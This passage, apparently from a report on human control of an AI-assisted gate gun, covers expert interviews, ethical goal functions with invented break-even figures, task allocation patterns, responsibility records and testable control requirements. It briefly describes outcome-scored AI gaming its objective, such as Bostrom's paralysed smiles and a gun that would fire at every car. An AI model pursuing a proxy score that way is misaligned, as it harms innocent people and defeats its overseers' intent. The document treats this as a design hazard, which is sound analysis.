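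*Moral programming* (Aliman and Kester, 2022) cites two findings by other researchers that also affect how to run the interviews. People tend to judge a moral case with more emotional distance in a second language, so interviewers should speak to local drivers in their first language. People also considered crashes involving self-driving cars more severe than similar crashes involving human drivers, whatever the cause. Interviewers should therefore ask about the same wrongful shot twice, once with the guard firing and once with the gun firing automatically.

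### What twelve experts meant by control

Even specialists may use the same word for different things. In 2025, van Diggelen and two researchers based in Australia published a study of how much their meanings differ. They used the repertory grid technique, which the psychologist George Kelly introduced in 1955 to study how individuals see the world. They interviewed twelve experts from the Netherlands and Australia for two hours each. Four were experts in human factors, four in engineering and AI, and three in philosophy, and one was from the military.

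Each expert considered eight systems. Some were familiar, such as a car and a remotely piloted Reaper drone. Others were more speculative, such as a tiny drone that hunts for one person's face, a robot that takes orders through a language model, and a "cogwar agent" that spreads false stories on social media. After a practice round with animals (a cat and a dog make suitable pets, an elephant doesn't), the interview went as follows:

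1. The interviewer picks three systems and asks which two are alike, from the perspective of control, and how they differ from the third.
2. The expert names both ends of that difference, for example "continuous control" and "set and forget". Such a pair is called a construct.
3. They repeat this with other sets of three to find more constructs.
4. The expert rates all eight systems on every construct from 1 to 5.

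The researchers added one construct of their own, moral permissibility, and ended with open questions.

The technique lets people choose their own words and still produces numbers that a researcher can compare. The twelve experts came up with 156 constructs, which gave 1,248 ratings. The researchers then grouped 111 of the constructs by hand into 17 common ones. To measure disagreement, they calculated the standard deviation of the ratings for each system and averaged it over the eight systems. Six of the common constructs show the pattern:

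| Common construct | Times mentioned | Disagreement in ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 16 | 1.3 |
| Destructiveness | 14 | 1.0 |
| Timing of control | 12 | 0.7 |
| Trust | 7 | 1.4 |
| Moral sensitivity | 4 | 1.4 |
| Team membership | 3 | 2.1 |

Autonomy came up most often, but the experts disagreed considerably about how much of it each system had. They agreed much more about when people exercise control. This suggests that an assessor will get clearer answers by asking "When can you still stop it?" than by asking "How autonomous is it?" The high figure for team membership may be less meaningful than it looks because it is based on only three constructs.

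No construct was common to all twelve experts. For each pair of experts, the researchers also divided the number of constructs both had used by the number either had used. The average was 0.18, where 1 would mean that both experts used exactly the same constructs. Nobody seems to have calculated this figure for repertory grids in other fields, so it is hard to say whether 0.18 is unusually low.

On average, the experts judged the cogwar agent the most morally wrong and the face-hunting drone next, but their ratings varied widely. Some condemned the drone because they expected its face recognition to be unreliable, while others saw no fundamental difference between it and a radar-seeking munition. They also disagreed about the robots that work like teammates. Some thought close interaction kept people involved, but others worried that it allowed dangerously loose instructions. Several said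 they needed to know more before judging, such as how the algorithm had been tested.

The twelve participants gave different answers, but the results don't show that their professions caused the differences, because the researchers did not compare answers by field. They could hardly have done so with only one military participant. The sample also included no civilians from a conflict area.

The technique may be more useful to an assessor than these findings. At the gate, the interviewer could ask people which two of three arrangements are most alike: the guard orders every shot, the guard authorises automatic fire in advance, or there is no gun and concrete barriers slow every car. A guard might pair the two arrangements with a gun, because both can stop an attacker. A driver might pair the two without automatic fire, because neither lets a machine decide to kill him. The assessor would then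 learn of a value without the guard or the driver having to name it.

### A card set for project teams

A project team that can't organise long interviews could start with a set of British military ethics cards created with the defence laboratory Dstl. The cards include discussion questions, such as who counts as a stakeholder and what it means to have a person "in the loop". The set also includes case studies, which cover what the AI is for, where the team started, what it found, what it did in response, and how it managed the risks in the longer term.

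One of them, *AI-Driven Command Decisions and Battlefield Recommendations*, concerns an AI that recommends strategic and tactical decisions to commanders. The AI would free several staff officers for other work and make a forward headquarters smaller. The team looks up similar systems in a library of use cases, lists everyone who might use the system or be affected by it, goes through each of the defence ministry's AI principles, and then imagines the best and worst outcomes. In the worst case, a commander under time pressure approves a strike based on faulty data about where civilians are, killing many of them without achieving the strike's purpose.

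This lets the team turn "support human judgement" into specific features. The AI should show how uncertain its data on civilians are, offer alternative courses of action and require further checks before it recommends an airstrike. The case study also recommends encouraging commanders to pause where possible, but that would be little help to a guard who has only 5.5 seconds. A team working on RivalReveal would have to move the pause to an earlier point, such as the daily decision to permit automatic fire.

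The cards do not include a procedure for settling disagreements, and the case study does not show that teams who use them build safer systems. Their makers describe them as a way to start discussion and warn that they do not replace an ethical risk assessment.

### Ethical goal functions

People discuss values in words, but some machines need values in a form they can calculate with. An ethical goal function is a formula that scores each action a machine might take by how well it serves the values people have chosen. *Governing ethical and effective behaviour intelligent systems* includes a goal function in its framework for human control of autonomous weapons.

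Scoring only the outcome is dangerous. Aliman and Kester quote the philosopher Nick Bostrom's example of an AI that is told to make people smile and paralyses their faces into permanent grins. At the gate, an AI scored only on deaths inside the base could do very well by having the gun shoot at every car. Adding a penalty for each dead driver would help, but a score based on deaths alone would still treat a driver who sped past three warnings the same as one the guard had just waved forward.

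Aliman and Kester propose augmented utilitarianism. Classical utilitarianism judges an action by its outcome, while their version also considers the agent, the action and the person judging, whom they call the perceiver or experiencer. It therefore scores the whole transition from one situation to another. A utilitarian could reply that a full description of the outcome would include the ignored warnings. In either case, engineers must give the AI data on what happened before the shot.

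Despite its name, augmented utilitarianism does not state what is right. Aliman and Kester intend it as a framework for recording what a society wants its machines to do. They build the function in four steps:

1. The participants agree how they will later judge whether the function works, for example by public satisfaction with the system.
2. They agree on a list of measurable factors that may count.
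3. Each participant decides how much each factor matters.
4. Somebody adds the individual functions together.

In a slightly simplified notation, the result is:

U(s, a, s′) = Σₙ Σᵢ wₙᵢ × fₙᵢ(Cᵢ)

Here s is the situation before action a, and s′ is the situation after it. Each Cᵢ is a factor or a group of related factors, such as injuries to bystanders. The function fₙᵢ converts Cᵢ into a score that reflects the view of participant n, who may think the tenth injury matters as much as the first, or less, or more. The weight wₙᵢ is the importance participant n gives to Cᵢ, and each participant's weights add up to 1.

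The participants, not the engineers, therefore set the weights. If involving a whole society is impractical, Aliman and Kester would accept a panel of experts from different fields who estimate what society would choose. The machine then lists its possible actions (fire, warn, hold), predicts the result of each, calculates the scores and selects the action with the highest. Elands and colleagues add that such a model can advise a person who makes the decision.

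There is little evidence so far that this works. In 2019, Aliman and Kester still listed first experimental studies as future work. Gros, Kester and colleagues (2025), in *Modelling societal preferences for automated vehicle behaviour with ethical goal functions*, have since built such a function for automated vehicles, because existing ethical frameworks were mostly conceptual. However, deciding how a car should behave in traffic is very different from deciding when to use a weapon.

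Aliman and Kester also warn that an adversary who understands people's moral intuitions can construct cases that the function misjudges. Attackers who learn that the gun holds fire for pedestrians could send someone on foot ahead of the car. The base therefore needs a defence that still works when the gun must not fire, such as a barrier that rises out of the road.

RivalReveal may not need a full ethical goal function. Elands and colleagues think a set of rules may be enough for relatively predictable systems in limited settings, and give the Dutch navy's Goalkeeper gun as an example. The gate is also a limited setting, with few possible actions. But even a simple rule such as "fire if an attack is likely enough" involves a judgement about values.

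### A break-even probability for the gate

The numbers here are invented. Suppose the participants score harm in arbitrary units, where A is the harm from a missed attack and W is the harm from shooting at an innocent driver. Let p be the probability that an approaching car is attacking.

- Expected harm if the gun holds fire: p × A
- Expected harm if the gun fires: (1 − p) × W

Firing does less expected harm when p × A is greater than (1 − p) × W, or equivalently when p is greater than the break-even probability, W / (W + A).

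- With A = 10 and W = 2, it is 2 / 12, or about 0.17.
- If other participants weight a wrongful killing five times as heavily, so that W = 10, it is 10 / 20, or 0.5.

The commander and the drivers' representative may both have said that they value safety. Making their values explicit shows that one would shoot at a car with a 30% chance of being an attacker and the other would not, so they can debate that disagreement.

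The formula assumes that the gun always stops an attacker and never hits anyone else. If every shot also adds an expected harm of 1 to bystanders, the break-even probability with the first set of weights rises from 0.17 to 3 / 12, or 0.25.

A flag from the AI is not enough to reach these thresholds either. Attackers are so rare that fewer than 2 in 100 flagged cars would be attacking at the error rates assumed earlier. But the same formula can justify milder measures. If the harm of wrongly stopping a car with a rising barrier is weighted at only 0.1, and the barrier works as well as the gun, the break-even probability is 0.1 / 10.1, or about 0.01. On these weights, the barrier should rise for every flagged car, but a shot would need much stronger evidence.

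### Why the weights cannot override the duty to distinguish

A serious defect of a weighted sum is that a large enough number on one side always outweighs the other. Suppose a fuel depot sits behind the gate and the participants raise A to 1,000. With W = 2, the break-even probability falls to 0.002, and the gun would fire at cars with only a 1 in 500 chance of being attackers. It could kill about 500 innocent drivers for every attacker it stopped, and this would still be acceptable under the weighted sum.

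The law of armed conflict does not allow this. Those who fight must distinguish civilians from fighters and may direct attacks only at fighters and military objectives. A civilian loses this protection only while taking a direct part in hostilities, as the driver of a car bomb does. The value of what lies behind the gate does not make an innocent driver a lawful target. Neither a vote by the participants nor a waiver from the drivers' representative can remove the duty to distinguish civilians from fighters.

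The system therefore has to apply the duty before it weighs the options. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) describes an ethical theory in which an agent maximises utility only among actions that satisfy the theory's other principles. Aliman and Kester likewise allow designers to impose legal rules as constraints on the goal function. At the gate, the system would first rule out shooting at any car that nobody has identified with sufficient certainty as an attacker. It would then use the weights to help choose among the remaining actions.

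The law doesn't set a percentage for sufficient certainty. If the legal adviser insisted on 0.95 (another invented figure), neither 0.17 nor 0.5 would be high enough to allow a shot. The participants could make the gun more cautious than the law requires, but not less cautious.

The law does require weighing harm to bystanders. Under the rule of proportionality, the expected harm to civilians must not be excessive compared with the military advantage the attacker anticipates. That advantage changes with the situation, so a fixed weight for bystanders can't replace the commander's judgement. A software constraint doesn't guarantee lawful behaviour either, because it only blocks shots at people the system recognises as civilians. The weapon review therefore has to examine how often the system fails to recognise civilians.

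### Objections to writing values down

People have long resisted putting numbers on moral questions. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) discusses the objection that human life differs in kind from material wealth and should not have a price. It replies that a utility function need not express the value of life in material terms. This is correct, since A and W are not sums of money, but it will not satisfy anyone who thinks that deaths cannot be compared at all.

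Setting a gun to fire at a threshold already implies a comparison between the harm of a wrongful shot and the harm of a missed attack. If the AI's score were an accurate probability of attack, an engineer who set the threshold at 0.9 would be treating a wrongful shot as nine times as bad as a missed attack. At 0.6, the ratio would be 1.5. If others refuse to discuss the threshold, the engineer still has to choose one.

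People who won't give an exact weight can still give a range. Suppose the officers put the harm of wrongly stopping a car with the barrier at 0.1, while the drivers' representative, who has seen the damage a steel barrier does to a small car, puts it at 1. With A = 10, the break-even probabilities are about 0.01 and 0.09. Below 0.01 everybody wants the barrier to stay down, and above 0.09 everybody wants it to rise. The participants only need to negotiate about cars with probabilities between those two values.

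This also helps with the objection that values conflict. Aliman and Kester do not expect people to agree on the weights, only on which factors to include, how to add them up and how to judge the result. That is easier, but still a substantial demand, because adding up can leave a minority bearing most of the risk. If nearly everybody with a vote lives inside the base, the total may look excellent while the drivers are much worse off. An assessor should therefore ask for each group's score as well as the total.

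Values also change. Aliman and Kester want people to update the function regularly, as they hold elections, and their later work argues that it must be easy to revise because its makers could always be wrong. But people may revise it at the worst moment. In the week after a bombing, for example, the survivors will probably want to raise A. Any change to the weights that makes the system more willing to use force should therefore need outside approval, as should any other loosening of restrictions.

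The hardest objection to answer is that the powerful choose the panel. Elands and colleagues expect that the government will probably decide who takes part, and they acknowledge that no established body yet judges whether a team represents everyone it should. Aliman and Kester refer to what "society" wants, but if the base belongs to a foreign force, the local people who drive past the gun are not part of the society that writes the function. Their framework also records preferences without judging them, so it would include any prejudice against the local population.

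The choice of panel can decide the outcome. Because each participant's weights add up to 1, the panel's break-even probability in this simple case is the average of its members' probabilities. A panel of five officers, each with a break-even probability of 0.01, would raise the barrier for every flagged car, since nearly 2% of those cars are attackers. If a drivers' representative with a break-even probability of 0.09 replaces one of the officers, the average rises to about 0.026, and a flag alone is no longer enough to raise the barrier.

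Writing the values down lets an outsider repeat this calculation with different panel members, but it does not make the panel fair. The assessor should ask the base to record who took part, who chose them, what weights each group gave and who dissented. If replacing one or two members would reverse a decision about force, someone with authority over the commander should make and sign that decision.

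## Dividing tasks and assigning responsibility

Once the base has agreed how bad a wrongful shot is compared with a missed attack, a person or the machine still has to apply that judgement to each car. Function allocation means deciding which tasks people do, which the machine does and which they share. It also affects who can fairly be blamed later, since people should answer only for what they could influence.

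### From lists of strengths to interdependence

The simplest method is to list what people and machines each do best. The psychologist Paul Fitts and his colleagues did this in a 1951 report on air traffic control, and the approach was later nicknamed MABA-MABA ("men are better at, machines are better at"). They rated people higher at improvising and exercising judgement, and machines higher at speed, force and routine repetition. At the gate, this suggests that the AI should watch the road all night, because a person would get bored, and the guard should decide whether to shoot.

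A list of which tasks people do better and which machines do better is a reasonable first draft for dividing the work, but it treats the human's job and the machine's job as separate. If the screen shows a guard only the car the machine flagged and not the road behind it, the guard can't check for bystanders, however good their judgement is. The list also goes out of date as machines improve.

Interdependence analysis starts from these connections. It belongs to Coactive Design, a method for building robots that work with people, which Matthew Johnson, Jonker, van Riemsdijk and Sierhuis and two others published in 2014. The analyst divides the job into subtasks and asks who performs each one, who could support them, and what each party must be able to observe, predict and direct. Part of an analysis for the gate might look like this (all of it invented):

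| Subtask | Performs it | Can support | Observe | Predict | Direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spot a suspicious car | AI | Guard | The guard sees which car the AI flagged and why. | The guard knows in what conditions the AI misses cars. | The guard can cancel a flag or add one. |
| Check the line of fire | Guard | AI | The guard sees the whole zone. The AI detects whether the guard is at the screen. | The guard knows where a stray round would land. | The AI can sound an alarm if it detects a person. |
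| Stop firing | Gun | Guard | The guard sees whether the gun is still firing. | The guard knows how long it takes to stop. | The guard can cut the power. |

The AI also needs information about the person. If it can't detect that the guard has left the desk, it may request permission to fire when no one is there to respond.

*Authoring and Operating Humanoid Behaviors On the Fly using Coactive Design Principles* (2023) adds colours to show where such a team is weak. Green means that a component generally works, yellow that it is less than fully reliable, orange that it is too unreliable for whatever depends on it, and red that it is missing or never works. Suppose the AI's detection of pedestrians is orange after dark. The guard is supposed to help, but the camera shows almost nothing in the dark, so the guard's part is red. Neither can reliably check the line of fire at night, though floodlights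 might help both.

The division of work can change as a system matures. In *A Fast, Autonomous, Bipedal Walking Behavior over Rapid Regions* (2022), an operator gives a walking robot a destination. The robot plans a path and then its footsteps, and the operator previews each plan and approves or rejects it. The developers used these checkpoints to catch failures early. Later they let the robot replan continuously, with the operator stepping in when needed. Approving each plan takes time, which an operator may not have when an attacker's car is approaching.

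*A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (2026) reports that one team used Coactive Design to design its operator interface for a 2015 robotics contest, and that a later analysis linked the method to the team's success. This is weak evidence, because contest teams differ in much more than their design method. *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (2025), a survey, criticises existing work on interdependence for assuming fixed task boundaries. The gate table, for example, would be wrong on a night when three flagged cars arrived together, so an assessor should ask for a separate version for each condition that changes who can do what.

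### Team design patterns

A team design pattern is a reusable description of how people and machines divide work and hand it over, whereas an interdependence table describes one job in detail. *Meaningful Human Control* (van Diggelen, 2019), a talk at a NATO seminar, presents a standard form for writing these patterns: the name, a picture, when to use the pattern, its positive and negative effects, an example, and the actors involved. For teleoperation, where a person controls the machine remotely, the positive effect is a clear single point of control and the negative effect is a heavy workload for that person.

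van Diggelen and colleagues later described ten patterns for work that may involve moral decisions, meaning decisions that affect human values. The first four are building blocks: a machine does a task with no moral stakes, a person makes a moral decision, the two work on one together, or a person watches the machine in case moral stakes arise. The other six combine or extend these. Their example is a surveillance drone that might intrude on civilians' privacy by flying low, and here it illustrates all six:

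| Pattern | What happens |
|---|---|
| 5 | A person watching the video notices civilians, takes over and decides how high to fly. |
| 6 | Before the flight, a person forbids low flying over civilians, and the drone obeys. |
| 7 | Several people set such limits before the flight. |
| 8 | People set limits before the flight, and a person also decides at the critical moment. |
| 9 | The drone uses a model of human values to decide for itself. |
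| 10 | The drone recognises that a moral decision has come up and leaves it to a person. |

The tenth pattern spares the person from watching constantly, but it can fail without anyone noticing. If the drone doesn't recognise the civilians, nobody will know there was a decision to make.

As a general rule, the group says people must make all the moral decisions and machines may only carry them out, which excludes any autonomous machine behaviour that influences a decision's outcome. Taken literally, this would ban RivalReveal's AI from flagging cars, since a flag influences whether the guard shoots. But the group's third pattern allows an AI to advise on risks and collateral damage, so the group can't intend a ban that broad. A more practical test is whether the person can notice and correct the machine's contribution before it causes harm.

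The group acknowledges that choosing a pattern doesn't guarantee control. Someone still has to make sure, for example, that a handover doesn't surprise the guard.

### Eight soldiers and a robot dog

van Diggelen and colleagues tried out part of their approach in an exploratory project for the Dutch Ministry of Defence. They imagined an unarmed, dog-shaped robot with the abilities they expected such robots to have in about eight years. In the scenario, an explosion hits a block of flats in the fictional country of Maresland. One team searches for victims, while another secretly gathers intelligence on possible attackers and tries to prevent a second attack. Each team has three soldiers and five robots.

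Eight soldiers experienced the mission in virtual reality, walking on a treadmill, and returned a week later for a workshop on values. Some thought control was important but didn't want to approve many of the robot's actions. The researchers therefore added a requirement to limit communication, and suggested that people could make more decisions in advance. The soldiers also felt less in control when the robot was out of sight and they didn't know what it was doing, so the researchers added requirements to show its location and activities.

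The workshop revealed practical problems that a designer might easily miss. The robot's cameras are only 70 centimetres above the ground, so it may overlook victims that a standing person would see. Also, an enemy who spots the robot learns that soldiers are probably nearby.

This was a good way to find requirements early, but the researchers had not yet committed to any of their patterns, so the study can't show which pattern works best. The soldiers also reported how much control they felt, but people can feel in control of a machine they could not stop.

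van der Waa, Verdult and colleagues (2021), in *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams*, did try three patterns, in which the AI had different degrees of autonomy. Experienced ambulance nurses played a doctor in a simulated pandemic, sharing out too few hospital places with the help of an AI. They felt in control when the consequences of a decision appeared quickly. When the consequences came much later, they felt less control and less responsibility. The nurses also made little use of the AI's explanations during the task, although they afterwards called them useful.

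The finding comes from a hospital simulation, and soldiers may behave differently, but it is worrying for any pattern that relies on decisions made in advance. A commander who sets the gun's limits may feel little responsibility for a shot it fires days later.

### Rehearsing the division of work

People often do a job differently from the way the plan describes it. PRODEC, the method presented in *The machine as a partner*, uses simulations to find these differences while the design can still change. The name combines "procedural", for experts' accounts of how the work proceeds, and "declarative", for a description of the people, machines and functions involved. The method has seven steps:

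1. Analysts break the job into tasks with the help of experts.
2. They identify the functions that these tasks need and who might perform them.
3. Developers build a prototype.
4. The experts use it in a simulation.
5. Analysts compare what the experts did with what the plan prescribed.
6. They correct the task analysis.
7. They return to the second step, or stop if the result is satisfactory.

The French MOHICAN project used PRODEC to develop JESTER, a virtual assistant that fighter pilots can instruct by voice. The analysts identified 21 functions and, for each, specified a role, the contexts in which it applies and the necessary resources. Three pilots then took part in five rounds of simulation. The missions became harder each round, and the developers upgraded the assistant along the way.

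The first round showed that the assistant should remind the pilot of the safe altitude and heading, a need the original analysis had missed. The developers added this to the next version. Pilots trusted the function in easy conditions, but their trust fell sharply when the mission became difficult and demanded more of their attention. The final version therefore included a running estimate of the pilot's workload.

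The method found a missing function in the first round, which is a real success. The evidence about trust is much weaker, because there were only three pilots and the missions and the assistant changed at the same time. *The machine as a partner* describes PRODEC both as validated in the project and as work in progress, but "validated" seems too generous.

A base could run a similar rehearsal cheaply with the gun disarmed. It might find that guards look out of the window when they hear an engine, instead of watching the screen as the procedure requires. The AI would then need to play a sound when it flags something.

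### Three patterns for the gun

The base could divide the decision to fire in at least three ways:

| | Guard approves each shot | Guard can veto | Commander sets limits in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Before a car arrives** | The commander authorises the guard to use the gun. | The commander makes firing the default for flagged cars. | The commander fixes the zone, the hours and the conditions for firing. |
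| **After a flag** | The guard decides whether to fire. | The guard decides whether to stop the gun from firing. | The gun applies the limits, and nobody decides about this particular car. |
| **If the guard does nothing** | The gun holds fire. | The gun fires. | The gun fires if the car meets the conditions. |
| **Who answers for a wrong shot** | The guard, if the display was accurate and there was time to judge. Otherwise, whoever approved the display or the time limit. | The commander, for making fire the default. The guard also answers for ignoring a clear reason to veto. | The commander, for the limits. The guard answers only for failing to report a known problem. |

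The first two patterns both keep a person "in the loop", but their results differ greatly when that person is distracted. Suppose the guard fails to respond to 2% of flags and otherwise always judges correctly. At the error rates assumed earlier, the AI flags about 100 harmless cars and 1.8 attackers a month.

- If the guard must approve each shot, the distraction lets through 2% of 1.8, or 0.036 flagged attackers a month. That is about one every 28 months.
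- If the guard can only veto, the gun fires at 2% of 100, or 2 innocent drivers a month.

The third pattern depends entirely on the limits the commander sets. The AI would flag about 1,200 harmless cars a year, so to keep wrong shots to one a year, those limits would have to exclude all but one of these cars. Restricting the zone and hours can't do that, because most of the harmless cars enter the same zone during the same hours.

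The base can use different patterns for different systems. The veto pattern could suit the rising barrier, where a mistake does less harm. For the gun, a combination like van Diggelen and colleagues' eighth pattern looks best, in which the commander sets limits and the guard must still approve each shot within them. This is safer only if the guard has enough time to make a real decision.

### Integrators

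*Integrators at War* (Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht, 2025) argues that questioning only the commander, the guard and the AI's developers after a wrong shot leaves out a third group, the integrators. Integrators fit an AI into an existing organisation and its other equipment, and they explain the developers and the users to each other. People commonly blame failures on "design faults" or "user error", and so overlook the integrators' work. The journal version, *Integrators at war* (Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht, 2026), counts project managers, human-factors experts, lawyers and systems engineers as integrators.

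Müller and colleagues write about AI that advises governments on whether to go to war, but the same gap can appear at the gate. Suppose the developers' software gives a car a score of 0.7, and they explain in the manual that this is not a probability of attack. An integrator connects the software to the guard's screen, which has room for one word, and chooses "HOSTILE" for any score above 0.6. The guard sees the word but not the score, and fires.

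Integrators may also lack the power to object. Müller and colleagues note that integrators are sometimes outside consultants whom powerful users can overrule or dismiss, so they may keep quiet about a risk. Müller and colleagues recommend mandatory training for integrators, minimum standards for their responsibilities, and contracts that reflect how much safety depends on them.

### Drawing up a responsibility record

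A responsibility record lists the decisions that could contribute to harm, who makes each one and what that person needs to make it well. The 2025 version of the integrators paper includes a table of questions that helps in writing one. The table covers ten topics, from whether to use the AI at all to what to do in an emergency, and has different questions on each for developers, integrators and users.

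The table also rates how well each group usually copes. Developers get the lowest rating for questions such as whether they should supply the AI at all, and users get it for interpreting the AI's outputs. Both developers and integrators get the lowest rating for emergency response. These ratings are based on the researchers' experience of advising technical experts, not on measurements, but they suggest where to look first. At the gate, an assessor should check early that somebody has the job of shutting the system down.

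A short record for RivalReveal might contain these entries, with a named person beside each one:

| Role | Decision | What the person needs | What the person can refuse or stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designer | Which images train the AI, and what its score means | Examples of local traffic and known attacks | Delivery of a version that fails its tests |
| Integrator | How the score appears on the screen, and how the gun connects to other equipment | The developers' manual and time with the guards | Connection of the gun, with a right of appeal above the commander |
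| Commander | Which pattern, zone and hours the base uses | Error rates at this site, and legal advice | All use of the gun |
| Guard | Whether to fire at this car | A clear view, enough time and practice | Any shot, without punishment for an honest doubt |

The base can draw it up by starting from the interdependence table and listing every decision that could lead to a wrong shot. It names one person for each decision, because a department can't notice a mistake or refuse an order. Each person then reads their entry and confirms that they have the information, time and authority it describes. If a guard replies "I can't see the footpath from here", the design has a fault, and the base should fix it before asking the guard to sign.

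The base should then test the record with imaginary accidents. In one, the gun kills a driver because the screen showed "HOSTILE" for a score of 0.61. The participants trace the shot back through the record until they reach somebody who could have prevented it. If they can't find anyone, the record lacks an entry or the system lacks a safeguard. They should repeat the exercise whenever the software changes or a named person leaves.

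### The responsibility gap and the moral crumple zone

Some philosophers think that no record could be complete. Andreas Matthias described a "responsibility gap" for learning machines in 2004, and Robert Sparrow made a related argument about autonomous weapons three years later. In outline, it goes like this:

1. People are responsible for a harm only if they had enough control over it and could have foreseen it.
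2. A weapon that learns may do things that its developers, commander and operator could neither foresee nor control.
3. The machine itself can't be responsible, because it can't understand blame or suffer punishment.
4. Therefore, some of the harm it does will be nobody's responsibility.

The second step is the easiest to attack. A commander may not foresee which driver the gun will shoot, but can know from tests that it will sometimes shoot the wrong one. The commander can answer for deciding to use it anyway. However, this makes the commander responsible for taking a risk, and the risk may have been reasonable. If everybody did their job properly and a driver still died, the death may have been an accident, as happens with ordinary weapons too. Sparrow's supporters could answer that an ordinary accident doesn't involve a machine selecting somebody as a target.

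The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish warned of a different danger, that people will blame the wrong person. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, a human operator absorbs the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent. Van Diggelen and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that suddenly hands control to its driver in a difficult situation, when the driver has too little time or information to deal with it.

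The veto pattern could easily put the guard in this position. After a wrong shot, an investigator would find that the guard had a working veto button and didn't press it. The log might not show that the guard spent most of the 5.5 seconds working out which of two white vans the AI had flagged.

The two problems are connected because the more an organisation worries that nobody will be responsible, the more it is tempted to put a person beside the machine and call that person responsible.

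### Assigning responsibility beforehand

The usual reply to the responsibility gap is that people can agree on their shares of responsibility before anything goes wrong. Armed forces already do this. A ship's captain accepts command knowing that they will answer for what happens on board, even when someone else is steering. Such an agreement works well against the problem of many hands, where so many people contribute to a result that it is difficult to hold any one of them responsible. If the agreement is recorded, the integrator who chose the word "HOSTILE" can't say afterwards that the wording was somebody else's job. The agreement also makes the tracing condition easier to meet, because it identifies people who understand both the system and their own duty.

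Signing a record of duties does not give a guard control. If the guard has too little time to judge, signing a record stating otherwise only makes the guard easier to blame. The people with the most power also tend to write the record, and they can shift duties down to a guard or out to a contractor. An assessor should therefore compare each person's duties with what that person could change, and move a duty to someone more senior when the two don't match.

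A record also covers only the decisions that somebody thought of. If an update to the base's drone starts to affect the gun's flags, the record may have no entry for that connection. It would be unfair to make one person answer for everything unforeseen, since they could neither predict nor prevent it. It is more reasonable to give that person a duty to look for such changes and suspend the gun when they find one.

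Criminal guilt generally depends on what a person did, knew and intended, so a base cannot assign it by agreement. A court might acquit a commander who had accepted responsibility for every shot, and the state could still owe compensation to the family of someone wrongfully killed. The record should name the official who will investigate a wrongful death and tell the family what happened. That official should not be anyone whose decisions are under investigation.

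## Writing requirements for human control that can be tested

In the responsibility record for RivalReveal, the guard needs a clear view, enough time and practice. A supplier could claim to have met these needs, because nobody has yet said how clear the view must be or how many seconds are enough. Boardman and McNeish define a requirement more strictly, as a statement about a product or process that is unambiguous, can be tested or measured, and must be met for the product to be acceptable. Designers work from such statements, testers check the system against them, and the customer can refuse delivery if the system doesn't meet them.

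### The six dimensions of human control

A NATO exploratory team divided human control into six dimensions. Five match the conditions the National Academies committee summarised, and the sixth is understanding of the system. The team treats each dimension as a matter of degree, so an assessor should ask how much of each the guard has and whether that changes when the road gets busy.

HFM-330, the NATO research group on human control, later drafted example requirements for each dimension, using "shall", the word engineers reserve for binding requirements. All the drafts concern people with appropriate training. The group put phrases such as "sufficient time" in brackets, as blanks that each project must replace with something measurable. In paraphrase, the drafts are:

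| Dimension | What the system shall provide | What the project fills in |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom of choice | Enough choice for the person to influence the system's behaviour | How much choice |
| Ability to affect the system | Functions for changing its behaviour, and a way to limit its effects, for example by time, place or permitted action | Which functions |
| Time | Time to understand the situation and the system, predict what it will do, decide and act | How many seconds |
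| Understanding of the situation | Information about the present, and about the likely future if the system will act unsupervised | How accurate the person's understanding must be |
| Understanding of the system | Information about the system's state | How accurate the person's understanding must be |
| Ability to predict | Information for predicting its behaviour in the conditions at hand, and a suitable place to train | How accurate the predictions must be |

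These drafts are templates, and most don't meet Boardman and McNeish's own definition until the blanks are filled in, because "sufficient" is ambiguous. Boardman and McNeish expect many of the acceptance tests to involve users in live or simulated conditions, which makes sense because inspecting the software can't reveal what a guard understands.

### How to fill in a blank

A project team can fill in each blank in five steps:

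1. Name the person, the decision and the last moment at which the decision can still make a difference.
2. Choose something that a tester can measure.
3. Work out what happens when the person falls short, and ask the people who set the values how often they would accept it.
4. Convert that frequency into a threshold, and state the conditions in which it applies, such as darkness or two cars at once.
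5. Write the acceptance test, including the result that would count as a failure.

For the time requirement, suppose (again with invented figures) that there are 5.5 seconds to respond to an attacker's car after the first flag. Confirming the detection and aiming the gun take 2 seconds, which leaves the guard 3.5 seconds to decide.

Suppose that in trials half of the guards' decisions take less than 2.5 seconds and 95% take less than 5 seconds. Suppose also that the times follow a lognormal distribution, which means that their logarithms form a bell curve. This is a common choice for decision times, because most people answer fairly quickly and a few take much longer. On a bell curve, the 95th percentile lies 1.645 standard deviations above the middle, so:

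- Standard deviation of the logarithms: ln(5 / 2.5) / 1.645 = 0.42
- Position of 3.5 seconds on the curve: ln(3.5 / 2.5) / 0.42 = 0.80 standard deviations above the middle
- Share of decisions below that point: about 79%

About 21% of decisions therefore come too late. If the guard must approve each shot, a late decision means the gun holds fire and the attacker gets through. The AI flags 1.8 attackers a month, so late decisions would let through between four and five a year. Meeting a requirement that 95% of decisions come in time would reduce this to about one a year. The present arrangement fails that requirement. Looking only at the average would have hidden the problem, because the average decision takes about 2.7 seconds, well within the 3.5 available.

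To meet the 95% requirement, the guard needs 5 seconds and the machine needs 2, making 7 in total. The base could get them in either of two ways:

- **Flag cars earlier.** In 7 seconds at 20 metres per second, the car covers 140 metres, so the AI must flag it 180 metres from the gate.
- **Slow the cars down.** To take 7 seconds over the existing 110 metres, a car must travel at about 16 metres per second. The exact figure is 15.7, and at a full 16 only 94% of decisions would come in time, so the specification for the obstacles should say 15.5.

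Obstacles look like the better choice because a concrete block works just as well in fog, while the AI may make more mistakes with a car at 180 metres, which is smaller in the camera's image. The base could also save part of the machine's 2 seconds by letting the gun aim while the guard is still deciding, but the gun would then point at about 100 harmless drivers a month.

The written requirement should separate the machine's part from the team's:

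- The system shall give the guard at least 5 seconds between the flag and the last moment at which an order to fire can stop the car in time.
- Trained guards shall make at least 95% of their decisions within that period.

In the acceptance test, drivers posing as attackers approach without warning during ordinary day and night shifts, at the highest speed the obstacles allow. The gun is disarmed, and testers time each decision. If the test fails, the base knows whether to require more work from the supplier or to change the display and the training.

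### The other five dimensions at the gate

The following examples give one requirement and one test for each remaining dimension. The thresholds are invented, and a real project would also have to decide how many trials it needs for a convincing result.

| Dimension | Requirement | Acceptance test |
|---|---|---|
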